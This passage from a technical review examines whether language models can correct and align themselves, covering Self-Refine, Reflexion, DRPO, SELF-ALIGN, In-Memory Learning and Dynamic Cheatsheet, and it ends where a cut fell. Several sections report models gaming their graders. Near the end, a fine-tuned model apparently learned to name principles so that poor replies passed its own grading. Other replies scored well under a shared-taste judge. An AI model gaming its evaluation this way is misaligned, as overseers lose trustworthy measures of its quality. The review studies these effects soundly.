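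The prompts contain examples of specific feedback and the revisions that follow it. The loop ends when the model requests no more changes in its feedback, or after four rounds. Nobody tells the model whether its answers are right.

Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks. The gains were large where quality is a matter of preference. In dialogue, for example, judges preferred GPT-4's revised reply to its first in 74.6% of comparisons. On arithmetic problems from GSM8K, revision barely changed accuracy: GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, although a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

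Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a loop for agents that try the same task several times. After a failed attempt, the model writes a *reflection*, a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently. A program stores the note and puts the most recent ones, usually no more than three, into the prompt for the next attempt. The loop needs some way to decide whether an attempt failed, and this varied by task:

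| Task | How the loop judged an attempt | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) | A program compared the answer with the true one | About 20 points above the same agents without reflections, on 100 questions |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | The environment reported completion; a hand-written rule caught agents that repeated themselves or took more than 30 actions | 130 of 134 tasks solved over 12 rounds of retries, 22 points above retrying without reflections |
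| HumanEval (short Python programs) | The model wrote its own tests, and a computer ran them | 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone |

Only the coding test comes close to working without outside judgement, and even there, running the program shows what it really does. On HotpotQA, the agent retries only the questions that a program with the answer key has marked wrong. Shinn and colleagues write that the agent corrects its mistakes without access to the true answer, which is accurate in the sense that it never sees that answer. The written reflections helped beyond the right-or-wrong signal, raising accuracy in one HotpotQA comparison by 8 points over an agent that saw only its previous attempt.

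### The 2023 test without labels

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran this kind of loop with and without the answer key. They tested mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (everyday questions with five options) and 100 HotpotQA questions, which the models answered without looking anything up. GPT-3.5 answered every question in the first two tests, and GPT-4 answered 200 from each. Each model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again, for up to two rounds.

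| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, one unaided revision | 75.1 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, two unaided revisions | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, true labels decide when to stop | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, one unaided revision | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, two unaided revisions | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |
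| GPT-4, true labels decide when to stop | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |

Every score rose with labels, but without them every score was lower after two rounds than before. Some of the drops are small (one point on HotpotQA is a single question), but GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by half after one revision. Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it toward one of them. In an arithmetic example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 60 yogurts at four for $5 cost $75. When asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a nonexistent error and changed the total to $37.50.

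Asking a model to find problems in its answer implies that there are some, so a better prompt might do less damage. Huang, Chen and colleagues tried several other prompts on GSM8K, and none produced better results than the model's first answers. They also argue that searching for a prompt that works on a benchmark requires labels, since you can't tell which prompts work without knowing which answers are right.

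### How an answer key makes guesses look like corrections

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with five options each and gets 76 right. A program with the answer key ends the loop on those 76. On the other 24, the "revision" is a blind guess among the four remaining options. A quarter of the guesses are right, which raises the score by 6 to 82. The next round has 18 questions with three options left, so it adds another 6, for 88. Two more rounds give 94 and then 100.

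The program guesses at random, so all the improvement comes from the answer key. Without the key, it would have to guess on all 100 questions. Because each guess differs from the current answer, the 76 right answers would be lost, and the score after one round would be 6.

Huang, Chen and colleagues did this calculation for CommonSenseQA. After two rounds, guessing blindly and using the answer key to decide when to stop would have taken GPT-3.5 to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% from its actual revisions. For GPT-4, guessing would have reached 91.0%, better than the 85.5% from its revisions. Guessing has an advantage in this comparison because the guesser never repeats a rejected option, while a model can. On GSM8K, blind guessing would almost never work because the answer can be any number. GPT-3.5's gain of 8.4 points there therefore shows that it could reach some right answers on a later try,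 even though it couldn't tell which answers needed one.

Huang, Chen and colleagues found a different problem in another Self-Refine task, which asks the model to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all the words, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. When the researchers put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first attempt included more of the words than Self-Refine's final revision had. Revising these first attempts with Self-Refine's feedback made them worse.

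### The same computation spent on votes

One unaided revision in this setup takes three calls to the model, and two revisions take five. The same number of calls could instead produce three or five independent answers for a majority vote. Huang, Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison for *multi-agent debate*, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Debate did worse than a majority vote over the same number of responses, so its advantage over a single answer may come just from having several answers to choose from.

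Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, compared revision and voting on five sets of mathematics problems, using equal computation for each. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. About half of the first revisions reproduced the original solution word for word, and the final answer rarely changed after four revisions. Their method therefore drops a solution once it stops changing and starts a new one. It tied with majority voting on three of the five sets and trailed it by up to 7.3 points on the other two. Every other revision method they tried scored lower. Revision saved time because a computer can check unchanged text in parallel. On 500 competition problems, the adaptive method matched voting's 84.6% with 41% as many sequential steps.

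A model could also use its criticism to choose among answers it has already sampled. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, work out how good the criticism must be to justify overruling a vote. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that an answer with $v$ votes is right, and $\rho(v) = p(v)/(1-p(v))$ the corresponding odds. Evidence $E$ in favour of an answer with $v_c$ votes should overturn a majority with $v_m$ votes only if

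$$\frac{\Pr(E \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(E \mid \text{wrong})} > \frac{\rho(v_m)}{\rho(v_c)}.$$

For example, if the majority answer is right 70% of the time and its rival 15%, the right-hand side is about 13. A checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a ratio of only 2, so it should not be used to override the majority vote.

Agrawal and colleagues sampled four answers per question from small open models on three benchmarks, then had either the small models themselves or a stronger model check the answers, using the same prompt and candidates. Accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 points lower than with voting when the small models checked their own answers, and 3.5 to 5.9 points higher when the stronger model checked them. The small models approved their own reasoning about ten times as often as the stronger model did. The stronger model had helped select some of the test problems,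 but the gains were similar on the problems it had not selected. The stronger model's judgement is outside information, so the gain isn't strictly self-improvement.

### What has changed since 2023

The paper's title includes the word "yet", and the models it tested are now old. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), almost every new system bases its criticism on external information, such as the results of running code or searching documents, and papers on unaided correction have become rare.

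Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, repairs a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

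Revision raises accuracy only if the model's starting accuracy $a$ is below $r/(r+h)$, where $r$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects and $h$ is the share of right answers it spoils. The more accurate a model is at the start, the higher the ratio of $r$ to $h$ must be. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones, so its break-even point was about 87%. It started at 89%, and revision lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

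Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, should be interpreted with caution because the first score is far below what that model usually gets on the test. The second pass probably made up for a poor first prompt.

*Reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, do much of their correcting while producing their first answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studies a blind spot in which models miss errors in their own text that they can correct in someone else's. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot while still writing an answer, and adding the word "Wait" removed much of it in other models.

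*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can correct an answer after completing it. It gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and let them revise up to four times. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist averaging about ten items.

| Share of answers passing (%) | First answer | After unaided revision | After revision with the missed items listed |
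|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can fix problems but struggle to find them. When told half of the items they had missed, the models fixed those and mostly left the others. This conclusion is partly right, but most of the checklists came from reference answers, so a list of missed items also reveals some of what the answer should contain. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% less reasoning after its first answer, and by the third turn it was mostly confirming what it had already written. Among the exceptions, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to the 2024 AIME mathematics problems.

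*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable averages. Self-Refine raised accuracy by 5.3 points on GSM8K and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but Reflexion without outside tools lowered it by 18.8 points on GSM8K. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single answer scored 92.0% on GSM8K, about the same as Self-Refine's 91.7%. Some of the GPQA gain may come from repairing badly formatted answers, because the first answers averaged only 18.6%, below the 25% that guessing would give on the usual four-option version. Models that already had built-in correction gained little.

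### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Defenders of unaided correction reply that these averages mix different tasks, and that revision should work best when an answer is easier to check than to find, as in sudoku. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, using a type of logic puzzle called SAT. The solver has to set each variable to true or false so that a set of short conditions all hold, such as "A is true or B is false". Checking a solution only requires reading through the conditions.

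On SAT, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 60.7% to 82.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of all cases. These results show that models can sometimes correct themselves without outside feedback. However, Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting over extra samples, which might have produced some of the same gain. Unaided correction is also least needed on tasks like SAT, where a few lines of code can check a solution perfectly.

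On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, the same procedure looked much more like changing answers at random. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but only 2.5 points of the final score came from questions it had also answered correctly the first time. The other 11 points came from correcting about one in eight of its wrong answers. Random changes can raise a model's score when it starts near or below the level of guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 34.2%, gained 1.2 points.

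Stav and colleagues divided a broad reasoning benchmark into its component tasks and had other models rate how easy the answers were to check. Revision generally helped more on tasks rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). For film recommendation, which offers little to check, the gains were negligible or negative.

Training can also improve the checker. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a trained verifier made repeated revision far more effective on hard reasoning problems, and that an 8-billion-parameter model guided by it beat a 32-billion-parameter model. This supports the view that poor checking is the obstacle, but because the method changes weights, it doesn't show that a fixed model can overcome that obstacle.

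### Explanations for a bare failure

An outside signal that only marks an attempt as pass or fail doesn't identify which of, say, thirty actions was the mistake. In Reflexion, the model has to infer the cause from the record of the attempt and its own knowledge, so the explanation it stores is still a guess, even when the verdict is correct.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined these explanations in existing logs of Reflexion, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. The agent wrote at least one reflection in 50 of the tasks. They call a task's memory "frozen" if at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of an earlier one, meaning at least 85% similar as strings of characters. Memory was frozen in 16 of the 50 tasks (32%). The agent needed an average of 7.6 attempts on those tasks, compared with 1.5 on the others.

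None of the 121 reflections on the 16 frozen tasks named the object that the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the environment restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

The 121 explanations come from the tasks with the most repetitive notes, so they don't show that all of Reflexion's explanations are false. The test is also crude, because a reflection can name the right object and still give the wrong cause. Dixit and colleagues took the correct objects from the task names, and a rate of exactly zero is surprising enough to suggest that those names might not match the logs.

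The same analysis covered three other kinds of task:

| Task | What the agent learned after a failure | Tasks with persistent failure |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| HumanEval | Which test failed | 4 of 23 (17%) |

Dixit and colleagues attribute the low figure for HumanEval to its more specific feedback. That is plausible, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and the HotpotQA figure counts questions that were never answered correctly, not repeated reflections. On WebShop, 56% of the reflections from frozen tasks described what had gone wrong, such as clicking the wrong item, but not why.

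To test whether the bad notes caused failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen ALFWorld tasks and erased the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks in one trial each, compared with seven and eight trials in the original runs. It did not solve the other 14 within ten trials. The two successes suggest that memory did harm, but the original agents also started with an empty memory and failed their first attempts, so luck or a change in the model could explain part of the difference. According to the original logs, ten of the other 14 tasks took fewer than ten trials with the supposedly harmful notes in place. Yet Dixit and colleagues count none of the 16 as solved under standard Reflexion, which is hard to reconcile with those logs.

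Dixit and colleagues also tried giving the model better evidence. A program searched each failed attempt for repeated actions and actions that had no effect, then added them to the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, though the new prompt also restated the task, which would help by itself. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections with the original method but solved only 2 tasks.

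## A model that writes its own behaviour instructions: tuning-free self-alignment

Most of the tasks so far have answers that someone could mark right or wrong. But whether a reply to a request for advice is helpful, clear or tactful depends on what people think of it, so the missing labels here are human judgements of behaviour. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, DRPO, that needs no new judgements of this kind. Language models write, test and rewrite the text that goes in front of a fixed model, and Singla and colleagues describe the process as free of human supervision.

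### What human preferences do in training

A model fresh from its first training continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or just add more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually fine-tune it on replies that people have written as demonstrations. They then show people pairs of replies to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. The reward model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$ is

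$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b))}}.$$

A reply that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Finally, the developers adjust the model's weights so that its replies get higher scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The comparisons show how much detail people want, what tone they like and when a model should refuse, but they are expensive to collect. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) counts 77,000 annotations used for InstructGPT and 161,000 for OpenAssistant, an open-source assistant. DRPO is based on the hypothesis that a model has already learned most of what it needs from ordinary text, and that a good prompt can get the model to use it.

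### Searching for a better prompt

The DRPO prompt consists of a *system prompt*, which gives general instructions, and two examples of queries with good replies. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, does all the criticism and rewriting. The model that the prompt is for only writes replies for GPT-4-turbo to criticise.

Singla and colleagues set up the search as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions made in steps. The state $s_t$ is the current text, the action $a_t$ is the criticism it receives, and a transition function $\mathcal{T}$ produces the revised text, $s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$. For the system prompt, one step works like this:

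1. A program takes a query from a set of 180 and retrieves the two examples most similar to it.
2. GPT-4-turbo picks two to five criteria that matter for this query. It can choose from a list of 14, including depth, empathy and safety, or propose its own.
3. The fixed model answers the query using the current system prompt and the two examples.
4. GPT-4-turbo scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion and gives its reasons.
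5. GPT-4-turbo reads all of this, along with earlier versions of the system prompt, and writes a new one.

If GPT-4-turbo picks $n$ criteria for a query and gives the reply scores of $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ on them, the reward is the average,

$$R = \frac{r_1 + \cdots + r_n}{n}.$$

A reply that gets 5 for clarity, 2 for factuality and 1 for admitting its limitations has a reward of 2.7. For a different query, the criteria might be creativity and engagement.

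The program uses *beam search* to avoid following a single line of revisions. In each round, it takes the two best system prompts, has GPT-4-turbo write three revisions of each, and keeps the best two of the six for the next round. After 20 rounds it has tried about 120 system prompts, on at most 20 of the 180 queries. This takes about 380 calls, 260 of them to GPT-4-turbo. The prompt then stays fixed, unlike the collections of task rules that some later systems keep extending.

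Before revising the system prompt, the program runs a similar loop on the examples, with GPT-4-turbo revising the replies in them. It keeps one version and generates one revision at a time, five times in a row. With no alternatives to choose from, it replaces each version with the next even if the next is worse. Singla and colleagues argue that the search limits the damage from mistaken criticism, but at these settings it can do so only for the system prompt.

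### One system prompt, first version and last

The search starts from a basic prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." In an example from Singla and colleagues, a model with outdated knowledge answers a query about recent news as if its information were current. The reply scores low on admitting limitations, so GPT-4-turbo revises the prompt to address this. The final system prompt for Mistral 7b, an open model with 7 billion weights, has a long opening paragraph and seven bullet points. The first bullet states that the model has no access to the internet or real-time data.

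This looks like a weakness that the search discovered. But Singla and colleagues had already asked for that line in their instructions to GPT-4-turbo, and much of the rest has a similar origin:

| What people wrote for GPT-4-turbo | What the final prompt tells Mistral 7b |
|---|---|
| Start with general instructions about being helpful and ethical | It is a helpful and ethical assistant |
| Mention limits, such as no internet and no physical actions | It has no internet access and can't act physically |
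| Mention avoiding malicious questions | Avoid illegal or harmful requests and suggest legal alternatives |
| Give tips on not sounding like a robot | Vary sentences, be conversational and show warmth |
| Critical thinking and creativity, as two of the 14 criteria | Encourage critical thinking and use vivid language |

Singla and colleagues identify some advice as specific to one model. The prompt for Mistral includes a warning against repetition, a known problem with that model, while the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo includes a warning against technical jargon.

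The full list of ingredients is longer than "no human supervision" implies:

| Ingredient | Source |
|---|---|
| 180 queries for testing system prompts | Three existing datasets, excluding anything in the final test |
| 16 starting examples, half about unethical requests | 3 from URIAL, a prompt that researchers wrote by hand; 13 from GPT-4-turbo |
| 14 criteria with definitions | Singla and colleagues |
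| Rules for the content and layout of the system prompt | Singla and colleagues |
| Choice of criteria, scores, criticism and all revisions | GPT-4-turbo |
| Similarity measure for retrieving examples | A ready-made embedding model |
| Final test scores | An earlier version of GPT-4-turbo |

GPT-4-turbo is the most important item, because OpenAI used human feedback to train its GPT-4 models. Sun and colleagues point out that small models trained on ChatGPT's replies indirectly depend on the human judgements behind them. The same is true of a model that imitates GPT-4-turbo replies included in its prompt. DRPO therefore benefits from a great deal of existing preference data, even though it doesn't need any more. It is also "self-alignment" only in a loose sense, since Mistral writes none of its own instructions.

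### Scores against fine-tuned models

The test was just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 queries. GPT-4-turbo scored replies to 800 of them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The other 200 test safety, and Singla and colleagues left those scores out because every method did well. In the table, "tuned" means the version the developer had already trained to be an assistant.

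| Model | Untuned, basic prompt | Untuned, URIAL | Untuned, DRPO | Tuned, basic prompt | Tuned, DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70b | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8b | 1.83 | 3.78 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | – | – | 4.14 | 4.55 |

The main claim, that untuned models with DRPO beat their tuned versions, held for two of the three models but not for Llama 3 8b. In that comparison, the tuned models had only a basic prompt. When both versions had a DRPO prompt, the tuned version did better for both Llama models and equally well for Mistral, so the prompt did not make fine-tuning redundant.

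The untuned models improved by about two points, which is too much to be explained by the judge's quirks. But URIAL's hand-written prompt already produced about three-quarters of that gain for Mistral and nearly nine-tenths for Llama 2. The URIAL result for untuned Llama 3 is doubtful because all five of its component scores are identical to those for tuned Mistral, which suggests a copying error.

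### The examples do most of the work

Singla and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the optimised system prompt, untuned Mistral scored 4.04 instead of 4.06, and Llama 2 scored 4.17 instead of 4.23. Tuned Mistral scored 3.67 with the optimised system prompt and no examples, and 3.66 with a basic prompt. The optimised system prompt, which took 120 attempts to find, therefore added almost nothing for Mistral. It helped GPT-3.5 Turbo more, raising its score from 4.14 to 4.34 without the examples. The examples alone raised it to 4.42.

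Other changes made little difference. Giving Mistral the system prompt written for Llama 2 lowered its score by 0.03 points, and replacing beam search with simpler searches lowered scores by 0.04. Singla and colleagues report no margins of error, so differences of this size may be noise.

Choosing criteria for each query seems to matter more, at least for the examples. Tuned Mistral scored 3.86 when GPT-4-turbo had revised the examples using a fixed list of criteria, even though these were the test's own scoring criteria and should have given it an advantage. This suggests that DRPO does more than tailor answers to the scoring criteria.

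### When the judge shares the tastes of the optimiser

Suppose a judge gives each reply a score $s = q + b$, where $q$ is the quality people would see in it and $b$ is the judge's own taste, such as a liking for long replies. A search that raises $s$ can raise either part. If the final judge has the same taste, the measured gain is

$$\Delta s = \Delta q + \Delta b,$$

and no number of further test queries will separate the two terms.

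DRPO is exposed to this problem in several ways. It uses one version of GPT-4-turbo for the search and another for the final scores, and OpenAI released the two less than three months apart. The list of 14 criteria includes every heading in the final test. GPT-4-turbo also wrote or revised the replies that the fixed model imitates.

GPT-3.5 Turbo with DRPO outscored GPT-4 with a basic prompt, 4.55 to 4.24, although GPT-4 was the stronger model. This is worrying because the whole lead came from depth (4.07 against 3.49) and engagement (4.58 against 3.53), which are easy to raise with longer, chattier replies. The two were within 0.04 points of each other on helpfulness, clarity and factuality. Some users may well prefer longer, chattier replies, but only feedback from users could show whether they do.

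Singla and colleagues report no human ratings of the replies. They read the optimised prompts and found no severe problems. They also read some of the criticism and judged it mostly constructive, though sometimes too harsh. This is a reasonable check for harmful instructions, but it can't show whether people like the replies.

Two later papers tested for circularity more directly. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 choose between prompts for answering factual questions by comparing the answers they produced. Their baseline was *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025), an earlier method in which a model also compares outputs. On one set of questions, Llama 3.3 scored the new method 0.18 points out of 5 higher than the baseline. Four judges from other model families scored the same answers and gave the new method leads of 0.09 to 0.20. Ten people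 also compared 20 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them, and on average 87% agreed with Llama. The gain was therefore probably real, but the final judges had reference answers, so their own preferences had less influence than they would on DRPO's open-ended queries.

*PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) optimises an instruction for values that people specify, such as tradition and security, using GPT-4o-mini to score the replies. Some replies scored highly even though they only named the values and added generic remarks, barely addressing the question. Circular scoring can hide this kind of failure. Jiang and colleagues responded by lowering the scores of irrelevant replies. They also checked their results with a judge from another developer.

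### SELF-ALIGN: sixteen principles and a change of weights

Sun and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in SELF-ALIGN. They used human-written rules and no stronger model, and they changed the model's weights. They started with 16 principles, 5 worked examples and 195 seed prompts, fewer than 300 lines in all.

LLaMA-65b, a model with no assistant training, first generated a large set of new queries from the seed prompts. It then answered them with the principles and examples in its prompt, and before each answer it noted which principles applied. For a question about a future president, for example, it would note the rules on candour and dated knowledge. Sun and colleagues then removed the principles, examples and notes, and fine-tuned LLaMA on the remaining queries and answers. The resulting model, Dromedary, could follow the principles without having them in its prompt. A last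 round of fine-tuning made its replies longer.

In one test by Sun and colleagues, which needs no model judge, the model picks which of two prepared answers is more helpful, honest or harmless. LLaMA chose correctly 77% of the time, Dromedary 85% before its last round of training and 83% after it, and ChatGPT 87%. That last round, which lengthened the replies, therefore slightly lowered accuracy on this test, though Sun and colleagues report that it improved results when GPT-4 judged open-ended replies. In the GPT-4 comparison, Dromedary beat two earlier assistants but lost to ChatGPT. They left human evaluation for later.

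SELF-ALIGN relies less on other models than DRPO does, and its human input is easier to inspect. But SELF-ALIGN requires access to the model's weights.

### Have people judged the later systems?

*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) comes closer to having models write their own principles. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights compared their replies with reference answers and proposed principles for improving the replies. A program kept the revisions that more closely matched the reference answers, and the models were then trained on those revisions. Win rates on AlpacaEval, which uses a model as the judge, rose by 8 to 10%. However, the method used both labels, in the form of reference answers, and fine-tuning.

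Plain-language principles may also be less portable than they look. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) warns that two models can derive different principles from the same data, and that two judges can disagree about whether a fixed principle applies.

Some of this work has involved people, mainly to check the model judges. In the *PICACO* study, three people scored replies, and their agreement with GPT-4o reached 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is the closest thing here to a human check on an optimised behaviour instruction, although people had chosen the values. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, however, URIAL's hand-written prompt scored slightly higher than the optimised text for both sets of cultural values that Jiang and colleagues tested.

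*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 to 12 human-written principles and no fine-tuning. The model grades its reply against each principle and revises it if any grade is too low. On one set of queries, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this cut the violation rate from 7.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 47.3% to 13.3% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Fifty people checked GPT-4.1's verdicts and agreed with them 89% of the time on one set of principles and 81% on the other, about as often as they agreed with each other. However, when violations are rare, a judge that never reported any could also reach high agreement.

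Bell and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the revised replies, and found that using it in the same loop could make the final replies worse. They suspect it had learned to mention the principles by name, which helped poor replies pass its own grading. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), 162 people compared replies from a model trained to follow principles with replies from prompting alone, again to validate a model judge. None of these studies asked people to compare replies with and without a behaviour instruction whose principles the model had chosen.

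## Rule collections that grow with use: In-Memory Learning, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE

DRPO finishes its search before anyone uses the prompt, but other systems keep adding rules during use. After each task or batch of tasks, a model reads the record of what it did, writes a general rule and stores it for later. This step, called *rule induction*, could help more than storing worked answers, because one rule can apply to many tasks that look different. A false rule can also spoil many tasks, so much depends on how the model finds out which attempts succeeded.

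### Notes on four invented creatures

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask in *In-Memory Learning* whether an agent can improve without human-labelled data. They wanted a task whose rules no model could already know, so they invented four creatures, A to D. Each description covers ten features, such as size and colouring, and each feature has two possible values. The first two features determine which creature it is, and the other eight are irrelevant. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 3,200 descriptions vary their wording, for example by calling a small creature "minuscule" or "petite".

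The model's notes start as "no idea", and the loop has three steps:

1. The model classifies 320 descriptions using its current notes, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The model reads these records in small groups and writes down, for each creature, the features that its descriptions share.
3. The model revises its old notes in the light of the new ones.

If $\phi_t$ stands for the notes after round $t$, and $\tau_i$ for a record containing a description, an answer and its mark, then

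$$\phi_{t+1} = \mathrm{Revise}\big(\phi_t,\ \mathrm{Induce}(\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_{320})\big).$$

Wang and colleagues distinguish these marks from labels, arguing that in real tasks it is often clear whether an attempt worked. But the marks come from an answer key, and with only four options they reveal much of it. One round of 320 blind guesses produces about 80 right answers, which the model can treat as labelled examples, and each wrong answer rules out one option. A program generated the descriptions, so no person had to label them, but the model still learns from an outside source which answers are right.

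Llama 2 70b and GPT-3.5 Turbo improved steadily over the rounds. Llama 2 13b improved a little, and Llama 2 7b improved at first, then declined. The baseline, Llama 2 70b with four labelled examples in its prompt, did slightly better than guessing. This is a weak comparison, since four examples contain far less information than hundreds of marked answers.

Wang and colleagues also tested separately whether each model could apply correct rules and whether it could write useful ones. In the second test, Llama 2 70b applied the rules each model had written.

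| Model | Accuracy when given correct rules (%) | Accuracy of Llama 2 70b using this model's rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7b | 37.1 | 43.3 |
| Llama 2 13b | 42.9 | 38.2 |
| Llama 2 70b | 58.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.9 | 45.1 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo applied correct rules almost perfectly, but the rules it wrote were about as useful as those from Llama 2 7b, so a model can evidently be good at following rules without being good at finding them.

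The notes were sometimes wrong even when the marks were accurate. In a simplified example, the notes on Creature C list a torrid temperature and lively activity. The three new descriptions are all of small, brightly coloured creatures, so size and colour are probably the features that matter. One of the creatures is motionless, but the model repeated its old notes unchanged. Wang and colleagues saw this in several models, mostly in the middle and later rounds.

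### A cheatsheet written during the test

Dynamic Cheatsheet does without the marks. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, give one model two roles. As the generator, it answers question $x_i$ with the current store $M_i$ in its prompt. As the curator, it reads the question and its own answer $\tilde y_i$, then rewrites the store:

$$\tilde y_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde y_i).$$

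The curator has no access to correct answers, so it has to grade the solution itself before deciding what to keep. In a second version, a program retrieves the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, and the curator updates the store before the generator answers.

The best-known result is on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt and 99% with the cheatsheet. With the cheatsheet's instructions but an empty store, it solved 19%, so the store accounts for 80 percentage points. Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination, stored it, and reused it on almost every later puzzle.

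Self-grading was safe here because the puzzle contains everything needed to check an answer, and a computer ran the program. The gain also depended on a single lucky entry, the stored program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept working by hand, never stored one, and went from 12% to 14%.

On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 23% to 50%, or from 7 problems to 15. The 23% is for a plain prompt without the cheatsheet's instructions on solving problems and running code, so some of the gain may come from those instructions. Sonnet also gained about 9 points on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, benefited much less. Suzgun and colleagues explain that it solved too few problems correctly, so its store filled with flawed strategies, which it then struggled to improve.

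### Three roles and itemised entries

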